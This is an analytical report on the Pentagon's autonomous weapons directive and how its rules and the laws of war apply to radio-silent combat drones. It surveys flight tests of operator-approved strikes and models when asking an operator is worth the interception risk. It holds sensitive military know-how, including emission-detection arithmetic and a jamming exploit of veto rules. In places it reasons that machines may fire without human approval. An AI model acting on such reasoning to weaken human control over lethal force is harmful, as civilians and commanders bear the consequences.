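The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), in effect since January 2023, is the latest publicly known version of the directive. Under paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b), a weapon system must complete engagements within a time, an area and other relevant limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement "or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

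Suppose a commander lets an aircraft attack launchers inside a certain square for the next 20 minutes. If a launcher drives out of the square, the aircraft has to stop or ask. If the launcher stays inside and the operator doesn't answer, the paragraph doesn't clearly require an abort, because the aircraft can still finish within its limits. But if the commander has made approval of each target one of those limits, an aircraft that gets no reply can't attack as the commander intended and has to stop.

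The earlier version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), limited only the time. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The requirement also became softer in one respect, because testing and training once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now must provide "sufficient confidence" that they do.

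Another change of wording matters more for an aircraft that gets no reply. The 2012 text required a system that had exceeded its time limit to stop or "seek" more input from a person. The 2023 text replaces "seek" with "obtain". An aircraft that asks and hears nothing has sought input but not obtained it. Read literally, the new wording means that an aircraft outside its limits can't treat silence as permission, even under a veto rule. It's unclear whether the drafters intended this.

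The 2012 directive also addressed lost communications. Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. When such a weapon was part of an uncrewed platform, its designers had to make sure that it would not select and attack new targets by itself if communications failed or deteriorated. It could still attack a target that an authorised person had selected earlier. An aircraft that lost contact could therefore have switched to its pre-approved bunker, but it couldn't have attacked a launcher it had just found.

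The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 text drops this clause. The clause was one of the conditions that let a weapon avoid a special review by senior officials, and a weapon that didn't meet them could still go ahead if those officials approved it. Dropping it therefore has less practical effect than dropping an absolute ban would have. The 2023 text also produces a similar result, because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from the review only if the weapon has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. An aircraft built to choose its own targets whenever the link fails has such a mode, so it needs the review.

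The remaining difference concerns aircraft that could choose their own targets but aren't supposed to. The 2012 clause required a design that prevented this, whereas the 2023 text relies on what the makers intend. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that doctrine and policy alone keep some capable weapons in the semi-autonomous category. An instruction not to use a function gives less protection than a design that prevents its use, particularly when nobody is in contact with the aircraft. Human Rights Watch (2023) judged that the new directive does not radically alter the old policy. That is fair overall, but the change affected the lost-communications clause, which was the only sentence written for this situation.

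The new directive still mentions lost contact in its definition of failure, which lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes. Designers have to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the definition adds that this doesn't mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". So it doesn't support the idea that an aircraft must always abort when in doubt.

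### Why the directive does not require consent at release

Neither version of the directive contains a general rule that a person must approve each weapon release. The central requirement is that designs let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. US policy doesn't prohibit weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted that dozens of militaries already use some of them, such as missile defences. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In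 Weapon Systems'* lists human judgment and realistic testing among the main requirements, but not approval of each shot. The Air Force's promise that people will make the release decisions for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft therefore goes further than the directive requires.

The choice between consent and veto still affects how the directive classifies an aircraft. An aircraft that fires only at a particular launcher the operator has approved is semi-autonomous. One that fires unless the operator objects is autonomous, because it can select and attack a target without further input. If the operator can override it, it is "operator-supervised", which is a type of autonomous system.

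Approving a whole class of targets in advance leads to the same result. An operator may select a specific group, such as a particular formation of tanks. A type of tank or aircraft is not a specific group under the directive, so approving "any launcher of this type in this area" does not count as selecting a target.

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this in cases of urgent military need. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment rather than people. Scharre observes that this exemption, unlike the one for crewed platforms, isn't limited to urgent or massed attacks. But a manufacturer would struggle to argue that an aircraft sent to destroy a missile site is defending itself when it fires at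 the site, or that it is supervised if the operator doesn't know it is about to fire.

### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. The White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the directive has had a fixed revision cycle.

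The memorandum doesn't cover what a weapon should do when it loses contact. Its general policy directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. A silent aircraft fits that definition poorly because the operator can send it a correction but can't monitor it, and so may not know that it needs one.

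By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public sign of a revised directive. Tan had still described the update as pending on 24 July. The department may have issued a revision without announcing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which could contain some of the rules on lost contact. The Congressional Research Service notes that the secretary must by law notify the congressional defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, but the public may hear about it later. Nobody outside the government can yet say whether the revision restores the 2012 clause, permits more autonomy after a lost link or makes no change on this point.

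CSIS sees a practical reason to permit more autonomy, since most of today's uncrewed systems need a continuous link and become useless without it. A silent aircraft already flies and navigates by itself, so losing the link would affect only its permission to fire.

In a letter to the defense secretary, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) raised the opposite concern, warning that a hurried revision could put friendly troops and civilians at risk. It added that adversaries might deliberately cause such harm by manipulating systems the department had fielded too quickly. For example, an enemy could exploit a veto rule by jamming refusals. The letter asked for answers by 26 June.

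Congress may also set its own rules. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and repeat its phrase about appropriate human judgment. It would also require autonomous weapons to let human operators supervise them and to include ways to intervene in or end an attack. The weapons would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data for their controllers and records of how they selected their targets.

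These provisions had passed in committee but were not yet law when the association reported on them in its July/August issue. Their effect on silent aircraft would depend on how the Pentagon interpreted them. A receiver that listens for cancellations might be enough if a weapon only has to include a way to stop an attack. But if controllers must have monitoring data throughout the attack, an aircraft attacking by itself could hardly comply while keeping silent.

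### The legal duty to cancel an attack

International law also imposes a duty, whatever rule the commander has chosen. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective or has special protection. The same applies if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Britain and France are parties to the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, although customary law contains a similar duty. Directive 3000.09 also requires the people who use these weapons to follow the law of war.

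Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify who has to cancel the attack, or to whom the problem must have become apparent. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that the duty extends only to people with the authority and the "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. The 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly describes a duty to do everything feasible to cancel. On this reading, an operator who can't reach the aircraft doesn't break the rule by failing to cancel the attack. Artillery crews can't recall a shell either, and shells aren't all unlawful for that reason.

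The dispute is over attackers who have chosen to be out of contact. A commander who orders radio silence helps create the impossibility later used as an excuse. Critics can point to the rest of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack. Those duties apply during planning, when the commander still has every option. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol also calls for even greater caution when the attacker is too far away to see the target.

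Defenders of radio silence can answer that "feasible" allows for military considerations, as Britain also stated in 1998. A transmission that gets the aircraft shot down protects nobody if the commander then has to send something less accurate. This is a good argument for not transmitting but a much weaker one for not listening, because an aircraft can receive a cancellation at almost no risk. A commander who also switched off the receiver without a strong reason would find it hard to claim that cancelling was impossible.

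Often the aircraft can cancel the attack without the radio, for example when its software recognises people walking up to the launcher. The law places its duties on people, so the responsibility falls on those who decided what the software should look for and how it should respond. If the software can't recognise the people, the danger may never become "apparent" to anyone. The legal questions are then whether the earlier duty in the same article, to do everything feasible to verify the target, was met, and whether the commander should have relied on that software without a person looking at the picture.

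A consent rule avoids most of these problems because silence prevents the attack. The hardest case arises under a veto rule, when the operator sees the request, recognises a school and sends a refusal that never arrives. The operator then knows of the problem and has the authority to stop the strike, but has no practical means of doing so. On Britain's reading, the operator has not broken Article 57(2)(b). The commander who chose the veto rule is harder to defend, particularly if jamming was likely, because under that rule the aircraft attacks if the refusal is lost.

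## What flight tests have and have not shown

Since 2004, uncrewed aircraft in several test programmes have attacked real or simulated targets with a person's permission. Much of the combat was simulated. The person approving the attack was in a ground station in the early tests and aboard another aircraft in at least one recent test. Published accounts usually identify who gave approval but give less detail about what that person saw or how the messages travelled.

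### Approval from the ground

In April 2004 an X-45A, Boeing's uncrewed combat demonstrator, dropped an inert 250-pound bomb on a ground target after its operator had sent three separate commands. SpaceWar's *J-UCAS X-45A Destroys Target* (2004) lists them as target confirmation, arm and cleared to release. The aircraft itself flew the attack, worked out when it was within range, opened its bay doors and released the bomb from 35,000 feet. The bomb landed within a few feet of the target.

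The operator gave consent first, and the X-45A then chose when to release the bomb. This order would suit a silent aircraft, because the reply could arrive at any time before the last release range and the operator wouldn't have to time the shot over a delayed link. But consent can go out of date while the aircraft flies into range, and SpaceWar does not report how much time passed between consent and release. The operator probably also had little to judge, because the GPS-guided bomb needed only the target's coordinates and SpaceWar does not mention the aircraft having to find or recognise anything.

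SpaceWar puts the test at China Lake, a US Navy range in California, while the Air Force Flight Test Center's *X-45A Joint Unmanned Combat Aerial System Performed Weapons Release Test* puts it at Edwards Air Force Base. The Center also describes a drop on 20 March 2004 in which a similar bomb landed within inches of a truck, but does not say who approved the drop. That month, an X-45A sent its operator a stored radar image. By the spring of 2004, tests had therefore included sending evidence to an operator and sending permission to the aircraft, but none of these accounts describes a strike that depended on an image the aircraft had just taken.

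In 2005 the programme moved on to targets that appeared in mid-flight. According to the Air Force Flight Test Center, two X-45As were flying a patrol pattern on 4 February when they received an alert about a target. Their software compared the two aircraft's positions, fuel and imaginary weapons and chose which should attack. The pilot on the ground then consented to a strike on the simulated anti-aircraft site. A second simulated threat, which was disguised, then appeared, and the other X-45A destroyed it. The Center mentions consent only for the first attack. The pilot may well have approved the second too, but there is no record of what the pilot saw, and a person's judgement would matter most with a disguised target.

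In the final demonstration later that year, the pilot on the ground gave two approvals, according to Boeing. The aircraft planned a route through an area of 30 by 60 miles, and the pilot approved it before they went in. A simulated threat then appeared. The aircraft evaded it and chose which of them should attack, and the pilot authorised the attack. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing X-45A J-UCAS* adds that the pilot checked the software's plan before authorising the attack. Neither account gives the time available for this check, but it may have been short, because an X-45A at the museum's cruising speed of about 610 mph could cross the area lengthways in six minutes.

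A plan shows which aircraft will attack and perhaps how, but it may not include evidence of what the target is. There was no such evidence to examine in these tests because the pop-up threats were simulated. The aircraft didn't have to fly close enough for a camera to recognise a launcher, as they might have to in a real attack.

BAE's Taranis came closer to a real request because the aircraft had to search for targets. According to AIN, it switched to an autonomous mode at a chosen waypoint and searched within a set box of airspace for targets such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. When its sensor found something that matched criteria set before the flight, the aircraft sent an image to the mission commander in the ground station. It set up an attack only if the commander approved. It then assessed the damage and needed authority to attack again.

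This is the fullest approval chain in the public accounts, and it follows a consent rule throughout. AIN does not report the size of the image, how long the commander took, or whether the aircraft released a weapon. The test team also inserted pop-up threats, such as a surface-to-air missile system, to see whether the aircraft would steer around them.

The mission commander shared the ground station with ten other people, including the pilot, a sensor operator and five technical specialists, all supporting one aircraft. That is normal for a new design, but it makes the trials poor evidence of how quickly a busy operator would notice a request.

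The team flew the new aircraft at Woomera in South Australia, mainly because the range was so large and empty that they only had to prove the aircraft would stay inside it. FlightGlobal reports that low electromagnetic interference was another benefit. The radio link therefore had less interference to overcome than it would near a defended target. Even at Woomera, manoeuvres could block the direct link to the ground station. Jon Wiggall, the flight test manager, listed this among the problems particular to an aircraft without a pilot.

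A range with little radio noise would be a good place to measure how far away a receiver can detect the aircraft, because faint bursts are easier to pick out there. BAE may have done this before claiming that Taranis could exchange messages without revealing its position, but it has published no results.

Taranis probably wasn't radio-silent for much of the test programme. Neil Dawson, the chief test pilot, said the aircraft carried a microphone so that people in the ground station could detect engine and other vibrations. If they were listening live, the aircraft was transmitting continuously. Engineers want as much data as they can get from a new aircraft, which makes emissions control hard to practise in early trials. Later flights may have been different, but the speakers AIN heard were not authorised to discuss the third phase of testing, which finished in August 2015.

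### Approval from the air and the American missile shots

In December 2025 the Royal Australian Air Force used an MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft built to fly with crewed ones, to shoot down a jet-powered target drone over Woomera. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft based on the Boeing 737, took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. An F/A-18F fighter flying alongside identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 moved into position, received authorisation from the operator and fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile.

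The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirms the shot and the E-7A's presence but does not describe the approval or the fighter's part in it. The manufacturer is the only source on those points.

In this test the operator didn't need a picture from the uncrewed aircraft, because a fighter crew had already identified the target. In principle the MQ-28 could have received the tracking data and the order to fire without transmitting anything. That arrangement gave the longest decision window in the earlier table, and it requires no request for weapons release. However, Boeing does not claim that the MQ-28 stayed silent, and the three aircraft shared data, which suggests that it may have transmitted.

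The first American shot came in July 2026 from a YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's two types of Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026), Mark Shushnar of Anduril, which makes the aircraft, says the company's software received a target track, an operator tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired an AIM-120 "as instructed". The target was digital, so neither the operator nor the aircraft had to identify a real object in the sky.

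Shushnar called the test a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". The phrase could mean the operator was too far away for a direct radio link, in which case the order must have gone through a relay or satellite. It could also mean only that the target was out of the aircraft's sight. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, declined to give more details, citing operational security.

The operator probably wasn't in a fighter. Crewed fighters had flown beside both types that summer without controlling them, according to D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*. A fighter first controlled one of these aircraft in early October, when an F-22 pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" to a YFQ-44A. The aircraft's software turned these into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Military Times (2026) had reported a similar demonstration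 in February, in which an F-22 pilot commanded an older General Atomics drone, the MQ-20 Avenger, over a tactical datalink. That test also included simulated attacks on airborne threats.

In November the other type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired its first missile, also at a digital target. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the missile was fired from an internal bay, whereas the YFQ-44A has no bay and carries its missiles under the wings. An internal bay helps keep the radar signature small (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*), so this is the American shot closest to the case of a stealthy aircraft. Neither writer identifies who approved the shot.

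The Air Force said that earlier YFQ-42A flights had verified "data link integration". That link connects the aircraft to its missile, so the result is not evidence about the link between the aircraft and its operator. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that the shot leads into a validation event in December, which may provide more information.

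The published details of the main tests are uneven:

| Test | Who approved | What they had to go on | Link to the aircraft | Simulated parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-45A bomb drop, April 2004 | Operator | Not reported | Not reported | None, but the bomb was inert |
| X-45A final demonstration, 2005 | Pilot on the ground | The software's attack plan | Not reported | Pop-up threat and weapons |
| Taranis search trials | Mission commander on the ground | An image from the aircraft | Direct line of sight | Pop-up threats |
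| MQ-28 missile shot, December 2025 | Operator aboard an E-7A | Tracking data from a fighter | Not reported | None |
| YFQ-44A missile shot, July 2026 | Operator, place not reported | A target track | Possibly a relay or satellite | Target |
| F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 | F-22 pilot gave the directives | Not reported | Not reported | Combat tasks |
| YFQ-42A missile shot, November 2026 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Target |

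In American tests, a fighter pilot has directed an uncrewed aircraft, and an uncrewed aircraft has fired a missile on an operator's order. None of the accounts of these tests describes a fighter pilot approving a live shot from the cockpit.

### What a closer operator gains and costs

An operator nearby lets the aircraft make its request at lower power. If a fighter 50 km behind the uncrewed aircraft replaces a relay 200 km behind, the aircraft can cut its power by a factor of 16 with the same antennas, which reduces the range at which a defender can intercept the request by a factor of four. In the earlier illustration, a defender's receiver 30 km ahead picked up a signal 44 times stronger than the relay did, and replacing the relay with the fighter would lower that ratio to 2.8.

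An operator in the air can also reach a low-flying aircraft from much farther away than a ground station can. By the horizon formula, an antenna on a 50-foot mast has a line of sight of about 30 miles to an aircraft at 200 feet, while a fighter at 35,000 feet has a line of sight of about 285 miles to the same aircraft. A direct link to the ground, like the one Taranis used, would therefore rarely reach a low-flying aircraft near its target.

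Distance adds so little to the reply delay that a nearby pilot saves almost no time by being closer. The pilot might still decide faster, having followed the same fight on the fighter's own sensors, than someone on the ground who has heard nothing for an hour. The flight tests have produced no published decision times that would show whether this is so.

The operator's aircraft has to survive in that position. When the uncrewed aircraft is 40 km from its target, a fighter 50 km behind it is 90 km from the target's radar. The radar in the earlier illustration detects an ordinary strike aircraft at 300 km and a very stealthy one at 30 km, so only a stealthy fighter could stay there for long. D'Urso reports that the US Air Force will at first pair its Collaborative Combat Aircraft only with the F-22, which is stealthy enough to make the position possible. An E-7A would have to stay much farther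 back because it is as big as an airliner and reveals its position whenever its radar transmits. The MQ-28's operator was in the air during the test, but in a war might be no closer to the MQ-28 than a relay would be.

When the fighter replies, it breaks its own radio silence, and its reply is more exposed than the request. An uncrewed aircraft with a directional antenna can aim its request backwards, away from the defences, but the fighter has to aim its reply forwards, so a defender's receiver straight ahead is inside the beam. If the uncrewed aircraft is 30 km from the receiver and the fighter is 50 km behind the aircraft, the receiver gets 39% as much power as the aircraft does. The fighter can avoid this by flying off to one side, but it then has to stay there until it has sent the reply.

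When the pilot replies from a second aircraft near the target, each exchange gives the defenders two transmissions to intercept there instead of one. Replying also puts the pilot at risk, whereas a reply from a satellite adds very little danger to either aircraft.

F-22 pilots are expected to control these aircraft over the Intra-Flight Data Link, which F-22s already use among themselves. It is harder to intercept than Link 16, and NextGenDefense describes it as jam-resistant, but jam resistance doesn't show how far away a defender could detect the link. The reports on the October demonstration don't specify which link it used.

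Short commands help limit the exposure. An order to attack a particular track might take 100 bits, plus 128 for the code that proves it is genuine. At 64 kbit/s, the fighter could send that in under four milliseconds. Flying the other aircraft by hand would take a steady stream of commands throughout the attack. The "high-level" directives of the October test could make the fighter harder to detect as well as spare the pilot some work.

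Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* notes that fighter pilots already fly their own aircraft, manage sensor data, assess threats and decide when to release their own weapons. Flying a drone by hand as well would be next to impossible. In another F-22 test with an MQ-20, described in TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*, the pilot gave commands through a tablet. The Air Force's 2026 budget included tablets and cables for the F-22 fleet, TWZ reports. A tablet is cheap and quick to install, but the pilot has to look away from everything else to study it.

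The October test paired one pilot with one uncrewed aircraft, so it couldn't show what happens when several aircraft request permission at once. Earlier experiments on operator overload suggest that delays would build up then. The E-7A avoids much of this problem because its onboard operators don't have to fly the plane. An air force may have to choose between a busy pilot nearby and an operator farther away who has more time.

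### What the human decides

Air Force officials had described the operator's role years before these shots. In DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel promised that "a person" would consent to weapons coming off an airplane. He imagined an airman going through potential targets and telling the drone which one to destroy with orders such as "live, live, die". Major General Scott Jobe expected that, at least early on, someone flying nearby would give consent using a button or a screen in the cockpit. Jobe added that the drone would be like an extension of fighter pilots' own weapons bay.

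The U.S. Air Force's announcement of the July shot contains two statements that seem to conflict. The first is the policy that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the second, General Dale White, who manages the service's major weapons programmes, said the tests showed that the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

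The decision to release a weapon can be separate from the sequence that carries it out. A person chooses the target and sets limits, such as a time, an area and a type of weapon. The aircraft then flies to a firing position, checks the range, prepares the missile and launches it. The X-45A worked this way in 2004, when its operator cleared the release and the aircraft dropped the weapon once in range. A pilot who presses the release button in a modern fighter also leaves many of the steps to a computer.

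The wider the limits a pilot sets, the less the pilot decides. If the pilot approves an attack on "this aircraft, within the next two minutes", the software carries out a decision the pilot has already made. Approving attacks on "any hostile aircraft in this area for the next hour" authorizes a whole class of targets in advance and lets the software select among them, although the pilot has set the parameters in both cases.

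The announcement points towards the narrower reading, because it calls the aircraft "semi-autonomous". Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, that term covers only weapons that attack targets an operator has selected. Jobe also spoke of an operator targeting "a particular track". But a press release may use the term loosely, and Jobe switched between a human "in" and "on" the loop. "In the loop" usually means that a person must approve, while "on the loop" usually means that a person watches and can intervene, which is closer to a veto rule.

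According to the same announcement, the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". This is hard to reconcile with radio silence, because the operator can't tell whether a silent aircraft has received an order. The Air Force may count instructions given in advance as command and control, or it may expect these aircraft to stay in regular contact with a nearby fighter over a link it considers hard enough to detect. In the second case, the request to fire would be one of many messages, and the danger would come from the link as a whole.

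### Nobody has reported listening

None of these accounts mentions anyone trying to detect the messages between the operator and the aircraft. An air force that had run such a trial would have reason to keep any result secret, because it would show an enemy whether the receivers tested could detect the messages. The lack of published results is therefore weak evidence that nobody has done the trials, and no evidence that the links are safe.

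The accounts show that the approval chain can work. Several designs, built by different companies over more than two decades, have waited for a person's permission and then carried out the attack. In the Australian test, the missile destroyed a real target. But these are reports of successes, mostly from the companies and services that ran the programmes, which would be less likely to publicise a test in which the reply arrived too late.

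None of the accounts describes an operator refusing an attack. If every scene in a test contains a proper target, an operator who approves everything gets a perfect score. A trial of operator consent needs some scenes where the operator should refuse, such as a launcher with a bus beside it, and its report needs to state how often the operator noticed the problem.

To measure how much a request for weapons release endangers an aircraft, testers would have to fly it with its transmitters off until it found a target it had no prior information about. They would also need receivers along the route, with crews who didn't know when to expect the radio burst carrying the request. Testers would then record whether those crews heard the burst, how accurate the bearing was, and whether a radar crew could use it to find the aircraft before it fired or left.

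One successful flight would show very little. If the receiver crews missed all ten bursts, the true chance of an intercept could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it was below 1%, the aircraft would have to send about 300 bursts with no intercepts. Both figures assume that the bursts are independent, so testers would have to vary the routes, the weather and the positions of the receivers. The result would apply only to the receivers they used, and an enemy might have better ones.

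## Whether consent is worth the risk of asking

No published flight test shows how often a request gives the aircraft away or how often the operator catches a mistake. Commanders still have to choose a policy, and rough estimates can help, mainly by showing which unknowns matter most.

### Four policies on one mission

Suppose a satellite has photographed a missile launcher in a field, and a few hours later a silent aircraft sets off to destroy it. Commanders could choose one of four policies:

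- Ask early. The operator approves a strike on that launcher in that field before the aircraft enters the defended area. The aircraft fires only if the scene still matches.
- Ask late. The aircraft sends a request every time, after it has identified the target.
- Ask only if the target differs. The operator approves the strike early, and the aircraft sends a request if the launcher has moved or its surroundings have changed.
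- Do not ask. The aircraft attacks whatever its software accepts as a launcher.

Suppose aircraft fly this mission 100 times, with all figures here being illustrative. The scene matches the photograph in 70 missions and has changed in 30. If the aircraft attacked every time, five strikes would be wrong. Four would be among the changed scenes, and the fifth would come from a mistake in the plan, such as a decoy that looked real in the photograph. With late requests, the operator catches 60% of the mistakes, but 10% of the replies don't arrive in time. Each late request also adds a 2% chance of losing the aircraft.

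| Policy | Requests near the target | Age of the evidence a person judged | Extra aircraft lost | Proper strikes missed | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ask early | 0 | Hours | 0 | 26 | 1 |
| Ask late | 100 | About 43 seconds | 2 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| Ask only if the target differs | 30 | Hours if it matches, 43 seconds if not | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Do not ask | 0 | No person judged the target | 0 | 0 | 5 |

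Asking for consent early adds no exposure and results in the fewest wrongful strikes, but the aircraft has to spare every launcher that has moved. A commander could widen the consent to any launcher within several kilometres. The aircraft would then miss fewer strikes, but the number of wrongful strikes would rise towards five because nobody would have looked at the changed scenes.

Tan describes a similar problem. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. Tan thinks doing so would arguably break the link to the human judgement behind the original order.

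Early consent can be more flexible than approval of a single field. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells, rate the risk in each and set a limit on autonomy there for a fixed time. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a suitably certified aircraft could attack a defined class of targets by itself. In a cell with a hospital, a person would have to decide unless the aircraft had a higher rating. The aircraft would carry the map and a clock, so it would need no radio link. When the time ran out, it would switch to its most restrictive mode.

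Carey acknowledges that the hard part is keeping the map accurate as the battle moves. This is easier with a silent aircraft than with a drone whose link is jammed, because the operator can broadcast a new map and the aircraft can receive it without transmitting. But someone still has to find out that civilians have moved into a cell, and deep in enemy territory the aircraft may be the first to detect them.

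### When asking pays

In the table, asking late prevents about three wrongful strikes but leads to 9.5 missed strikes and the loss of two aircraft. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad each outcome is. A simple test compares asking late under a consent rule with firing without asking. The weights given to the outcomes are in arbitrary units, and only their ratios matter.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
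|---|---|---:|
| e | Chance that the strike is wrong | 0.05 |
| d | Chance that the operator catches a wrong strike | 0.6 |
| m | Chance that no timely reply comes | 0.1 |
| q | Added chance of losing the aircraft | 0.02 |
| W | Cost of a wrongful strike | 100 |
| V | Cost of a missed strike | 10 |
| L | Cost of a lost aircraft | 40 |

If the aircraft fires without asking, the expected cost of wrongful strikes is eW. If it asks, a wrongful strike happens only when the reply arrives in time (probability 1 − m) and the operator misses the mistake (probability 1 − d). Asking also adds an expected cost of qL for lost aircraft and m(1 − e)V for proper strikes that fail because no reply came. It therefore pays if:

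eW[1 − (1 − m)(1 − d)] > qL + m(1 − e)V

With the values in the table, asking prevents an expected loss of 3.2 and adds one of 1.75, so it is worth the risk. It stops being worth the risk when q, the added chance of losing the aircraft, exceeds about 5.6%. This chance should be lower than the chance that the defenders intercept the transmission, because they still have to find the aircraft and hit it.

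The next table changes the inputs.

| Case | Asking saves | Asking costs | Highest q at which asking pays |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base values | 3.2 | 1.75 | 5.6% |
| Hurried operator (d = 0.2) | 1.4 | 1.75 | 1.1% |
| Cheap aircraft (L = 4) | 3.2 | 1.03 | 56% |
| Hurried operator and cheap aircraft | 1.4 | 1.03 | 11% |
| Operator refuses a tenth of proper strikes | 3.2 | 2.61 | 3.5% |
| Heavy jamming (m = 0.5) | 4.0 | 5.55 | Never pays |
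| Clearer target (e = 0.01) | 0.64 | 1.79 | Never pays |

A hurried operator can make the request pointless. On the base values, asking is worthwhile only if the operator catches at least 28% of wrong strikes. If the operator approves everything, asking isn't worthwhile even when transmitting carries no risk, because lost replies stop far more proper strikes than wrong ones. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that military AI may pick targets faster than people can authenticate them.

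Asking is much easier to justify when the aircraft is cheap, but the 56% limit in the table is too high because it leaves out the value of the strike. The attackers lose that too if the defenders shoot the aircraft down before it fires. Including it raises L from 4 to about 14 and lowers the limit to about 16%.

The basic test leaves out proper strikes that the operator refuses by mistake. If r is the chance of such a refusal, asking reduces the expected value by a further (1 − m)(1 − e)rV. With the base values, asking is no longer worthwhile once r exceeds about 17%. The West Point cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials. That is probably too high an estimate of r, but an operator who refused proper strikes anywhere near that often would do more harm than good.

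Asking is also not worth the risk when the target is clear enough, which on the base values means an e below about 2.8%. It therefore makes sense to ask only when the scene has changed. In the 100 missions, the chance of a wrong strike is 1.4% when the scene matches the photograph and 13% when it doesn't. With the same loss values, asking only when the scene doesn't match has an expected loss of about 2.9 per mission, compared with 5 for not asking and about 3.6 for asking either early or late.

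The result depends on how reliably the software detects changes in the scene. If it detects only half of them, wrongful strikes rise to 3.7 per 100 missions and the policy becomes worse than asking every time. The policy is better than asking every time only if the software detects at least 70% of changes. Engineers could make the software more sensitive, but false alarms would then produce more radio bursts near the target.

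### Surprise, survival and fleeting targets

A request can give away the surprise that stealth was meant to provide. Once the defenders hear it, they may be ready for every aircraft after the first. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* says human review may be both a safeguard and "a structural disadvantage" against an enemy operating at machine speed. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (Petraeus and Flanagan, 2026) reports that electronic warfare in eastern Ukraine is already cutting the links between operators and their machines.

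Frank Kendall, US Air Force secretary from 2021 to 2025, said in December 2023, "If the human being is in the loop, you will lose." Breaking Defense (2024), which reports the remark, explains that he was worried about fully computer-controlled opponents. Kendall also said that people could still supervise. His argument is a serious one in an air battle, but attacking a parked launcher rarely depends on reaction speed. The aircraft in the base case has 62 seconds and needs about 43. His argument is stronger when haze cuts the window to 21 seconds.

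By July 2026 Kendall was arguing that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person. According to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), Kendall added that "you got to be confident of that". Kendall's evidence included a flight in an F-16 whose AI, in Kendall's view, flew as well as the experienced pilot in the other aircraft. The flying was impressive, but it is little evidence of whether software can recognise a school bus beside a launcher.

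Legal scholars also disagree about how to compare people with machines. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons measure them against an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. Bo's reply disputes that these weapons will be far more accurate than people and finds the comparison flawed. For a silent aircraft, the comparison matters less than either side suggests, because the operator checks the software's answer and doesn't replace it. An operator who is worse than the software at recognising launchers can still be worth asking if they make different mistakes from the software's and rarely refuse a proper strike.

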